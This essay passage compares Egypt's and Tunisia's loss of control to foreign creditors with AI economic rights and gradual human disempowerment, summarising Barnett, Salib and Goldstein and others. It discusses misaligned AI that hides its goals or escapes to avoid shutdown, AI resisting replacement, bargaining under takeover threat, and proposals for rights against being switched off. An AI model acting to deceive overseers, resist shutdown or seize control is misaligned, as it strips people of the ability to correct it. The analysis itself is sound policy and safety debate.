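Suppose the economy doubles every few years, and each time people's share of it falls by a tenth because AI systems keep some of the new wealth. After seven doublings, people would own 48 per cent of the economy but be 61 times as rich as before, so few would feel they were losing anything. Owners can also lose an asset by having to sell it at the wrong time, as Ismail did with his canal shares.

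Readers of the essay disagreed about whether such a loss would matter. One suggested that people should come to see sophisticated AI systems as people too, which would make sharing control with them less bad. Another asked whether this was just "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Egypt's history gives another reason to doubt them. Financial control there led to mutiny and war within six years, so loss of control may stop being gradual once the people losing it begin to resist.

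### The case for letting AI systems trade

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that giving AI systems economic rights would make a takeover less likely. He starts with systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people did not intend, but are too weak to seize power. People can modify these systems or switch them off, which gives the systems good reason to hide their goals or try to escape. If they could own property and sign contracts, they could pursue those goals openly.

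Barnett's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If fraud might get it shut down, and it can earn money and buy paperclips legally, honest trade is the better strategy.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this idea formally in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company that owns a misaligned AI will want to replace it, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 80 per cent, for example, is worth much more than one with an overlap of 40 per cent. An AI capable of planning would expect this and resist, and people would expect it to resist. Each side would then do best to disable the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

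A legal right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because people could withdraw it as soon as it worked against their interests. Salib and Goldstein think trade would work better, since both sides gain from every exchange. People might supply computing power, for example, and receive a cure for a cancer. The future gains from billions of such contracts could be worth more than a victory. Even then, peace would not be certain, because a side that expected an attack would still do best to attack.

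When war would destroy resources, both sides can also gain from a bargain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 per cent.

The bargain depends heavily on each side's chance of winning a war. If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from a war and people could expect 8. Both sides would gain from a peaceful deal that left people with only 10 per cent. Trade and bargaining can thus prevent violence without preserving human control. The bey of Tunis made a bargain of this kind when he signed the Treaty of Bardo.

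Salib and Goldstein expect trade to continue even if AI becomes better than people at every task. Suppose an AI can either do research worth £1,000 or repair two servers in an hour, while a person can repair one. The AI gives up £500 of research for each server it repairs, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that to do the repair. It gains only while its time is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would also end if AI systems were short of something people need to live, such as energy.

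Rights could also let an AI use accumulated wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needs to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI escape control, not on the harm done so far. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to privacy or to copy themselves.

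### Two objections

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviews Assadi, who works for a company that sells AI training environments. Assadi thinks property rights could protect people even if their work had no value, because an AI that helped take their property would have to fear losing its own if newer systems made it obsolete. Filan objects that AI systems could agree to expropriate only owners who produce nothing. Assadi answers that any of them might expect to become such an owner eventually.

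The Law of Liquidation is evidence for Filan's view. It treated Egyptian creditors much worse than foreign ones, yet the price of the foreigners' bonds rose. Foreign bondholders had little reason to fear similar treatment, because their governments protected them. An AI with powerful allies might likewise expect its own property to be safe even while people lost theirs.

Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, argues that no set of rights removes the motive for deception. Whatever the legal limits are, some AI systems will gain by breaking them and will look for ways to do so. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make more if it can own property, and could make still more if it could also profit from secretly releasing a pandemic.

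Barnett answers that people also have different goals, yet mostly live in peace because laws make cooperation worthwhile. Byrnes thinks people obey laws largely because they want to fit in, which an AI might not care about. Barnett's argument is more convincing for AI systems of roughly human ability, which courts could catch and punish, than for systems that could expect to escape punishment.

### What an AI system can own and sign today

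Salib and Goldstein write that under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that create them and have no legal rights or duties of their own. A contract between a person and an AI is "unenforceable at best", and judges are unlikely to ignore written law to enforce one. Companies also have little reason to give an old model its own bank account.

Software can place orders and make payments for a person or company that has authorised it, but the money belongs to that person or company. An AI has no legal duties, so it cannot owe damages, and a victim has to look for a responsible human or company. Most legal proposals so far would hold people accountable for misusing AI. Salib and Goldstein expect this approach to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

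An AI today therefore has no claim like a bondholder's, but its owner can have one, which matters if people use AI to gain power over others.

### From a useful service to a veto

Foreign control of Egypt began with loans that Khedive Ismail wanted. The AI counterpart is a cheap service that replaces staff. Such services already exist, and Kulveit and colleagues mention automated systems for trading, logistics and product recommendations. A government can cancel these services, an option Ismail did not have with the bonds he had sold.

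Cancelling an AI service may become harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace, so a ministry that cancelled after ten years might have nobody left who could do the work. Similarly, Ismail could not stop borrowing through treasury bonds without defaulting. But a government that depends on AI has no equivalent of a loan contract, which sets out what the borrower owes and when, so it may not see what it is giving up.

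The khedive and the bey then pledged taxes to their creditors. No AI system has such a claim, but *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes something similar, which is to give advanced AI systems permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computing power they need to exist. A government might then be unable to shut down a data centre to power hospitals during an electricity shortage. The Caisse had comparable protection, since even the British occupiers would not take its money without the other powers' consent.

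European officials also gained influence by understanding Egypt's accounts better than its ministers did. An AI that forecast revenue or drafted laws could become as hard to overrule as the British financial adviser was. AI already helps draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and Kulveit and colleagues think politicians may come to rely on it to know what the law is.

An inflated forecast of Egypt's revenue determined policy in 1876 by making a high interest rate look affordable. If a ministry relied on an AI for its forecasts and had no staff able to check them, an error or a deliberate bias could have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they make. Refusing expert help would also have drawbacks. In Egypt, the Europeans' better records protected peasants from dishonest tax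 collectors.

Two European ministers briefly held a veto over the Egyptian cabinet, and software has similar power only in limited forms. Banks use software that blocks suspicious payments, but they can overrule or replace it. Egypt could not dismiss the later controllers on its own, and an AI would have similar protection if it had a right not to be switched off.

Some experts fear that AI rights would lead to this. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that the law could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as it already balances people's rights against one another. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that taking an AI offline for a time may do it no permanent harm. If so, people could switch it off first and hold a hearing afterwards. But this would work only if they could do without the service. If hospitals or payment systems depended on the AI,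 officials might hesitate to switch it off even if the law allowed them to.

The European powers also treated resistance as a breach of agreement. Germany did this with the notables' debt plan, and Gladstone did it with the Chamber's claim to vote on the budget. Similarly, a parliament that voted to cut AI systems' computing power could be accused of breaking the systems' contracts. No AI can bring such a claim today, although the company that owns it might.

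Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about whether political rights for AI would make people safer. They point out that foreigners in the United States can enforce contracts but can't vote in federal elections, and that governments rarely tax such groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Egypt's bondholders had no vote in Egypt either, but through their own governments they gained more influence over the country's budget than the Chamber had. Denying AI systems the vote would therefore not be enough to keep them out of politics, and the ban on buying political influence would matter more.

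### Where the comparison breaks down

The creditors' contracts had such force in Egypt because Britain and France had navies that could enforce them. Ismail broke the rules of the debt settlement when it suited him, until both governments pressed for his removal. Most other countries that defaulted kept their independence.

An AI's property would depend on human judges and police. If a parliament cancelled the AI's contracts, the AI would have no navy to enforce them. This would change if AI systems also ran the army and the police. Governments today rely on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that automation could remove this check. One can therefore tell little about the danger from how much AI systems own without also knowing who controls the forces that protect their property.

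Egypt's and Tunisia's creditors were also rivals, and the creditors' governments at times restrained one another. Thousands of copies of one AI model might share the same goals and have no reason to restrain one another. Salib and Goldstein warn that economic rights might no longer encourage peace if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. *Against Coercion* argues, more hopefully, that AI systems would value a legal order partly because it protected them from each other.

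That hope depends on AI systems having different goals, and even then people would have only limited protection. Rivalry among the European powers did not save Ismail in 1879, and in 1904 Britain and France settled their differences at the expense of Egypt and Morocco.

The bondholders plainly wanted money, so Egypt could negotiate lower interest with them. They also needed taxpayers who could keep paying. People may not know what a misaligned AI wants, so they could not be sure which settlement would satisfy it. *Against Coercion* acknowledges the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept a legal order only while that order was useful to it. An AI that did not need human labour would have no economic reason to keep people prosperous.

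The contrast is weaker for the governments behind the creditors, since France denied any threat to the bey's independence only weeks before it imposed a protectorate.

### People who use AI to dominate others

The history of the debt commissions fits a government or company that uses AI for its own ends much better than it fits an AI acting alone. Companies can already own property and go to court, and governments have armies. Their aims are also easier to understand than those of a misaligned AI.

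*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments increasingly rely on a small number of firms and jurisdictions for AI. In much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, according to Just Security, governments provide land and electricity for foreign data centres while foreign firms keep the models and the chips. Foreigners similarly owned railways and estates in Tunisia, which drew foreign consuls into local disputes.

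Some governments are trying to gain more control over AI. Carnegie (2026) describes an AI infrastructure deal that India and the United Arab Emirates signed in February 2026 as a new phase in sovereign AI, meaning AI under a country's own control. But a country can replace one foreign supplier with another and still be dependent, as the bey found when British companies in Tunisia failed and French ones took over many of their ventures.

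Reed summarises an argument by Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, that countries without their own frontier AI (the most capable models) could lose much of their independence. A dominant supplier might demand land, a military base or a natural resource, and a country that needed the supplier's AI would have little economic leverage to refuse. Leicht wants democratic middle powers to build frontier models together, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years.

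To pay for this, governments would have to take on debt for a speculative project with no business case, and the United States could press them to stop. Egypt's rulers also borrowed to modernise, partly to withstand stronger states, and the loans gave those states a reason to intervene. A group of rich democracies would be in a much better position because it could borrow more cheaply and would not have to pledge its customs revenue to foreign bankers. A poorer country that borrowed from its own AI supplier would be closer to Egypt's position. If it missed a payment, the supplier could cut off the service that its government and companies had come to rely on.
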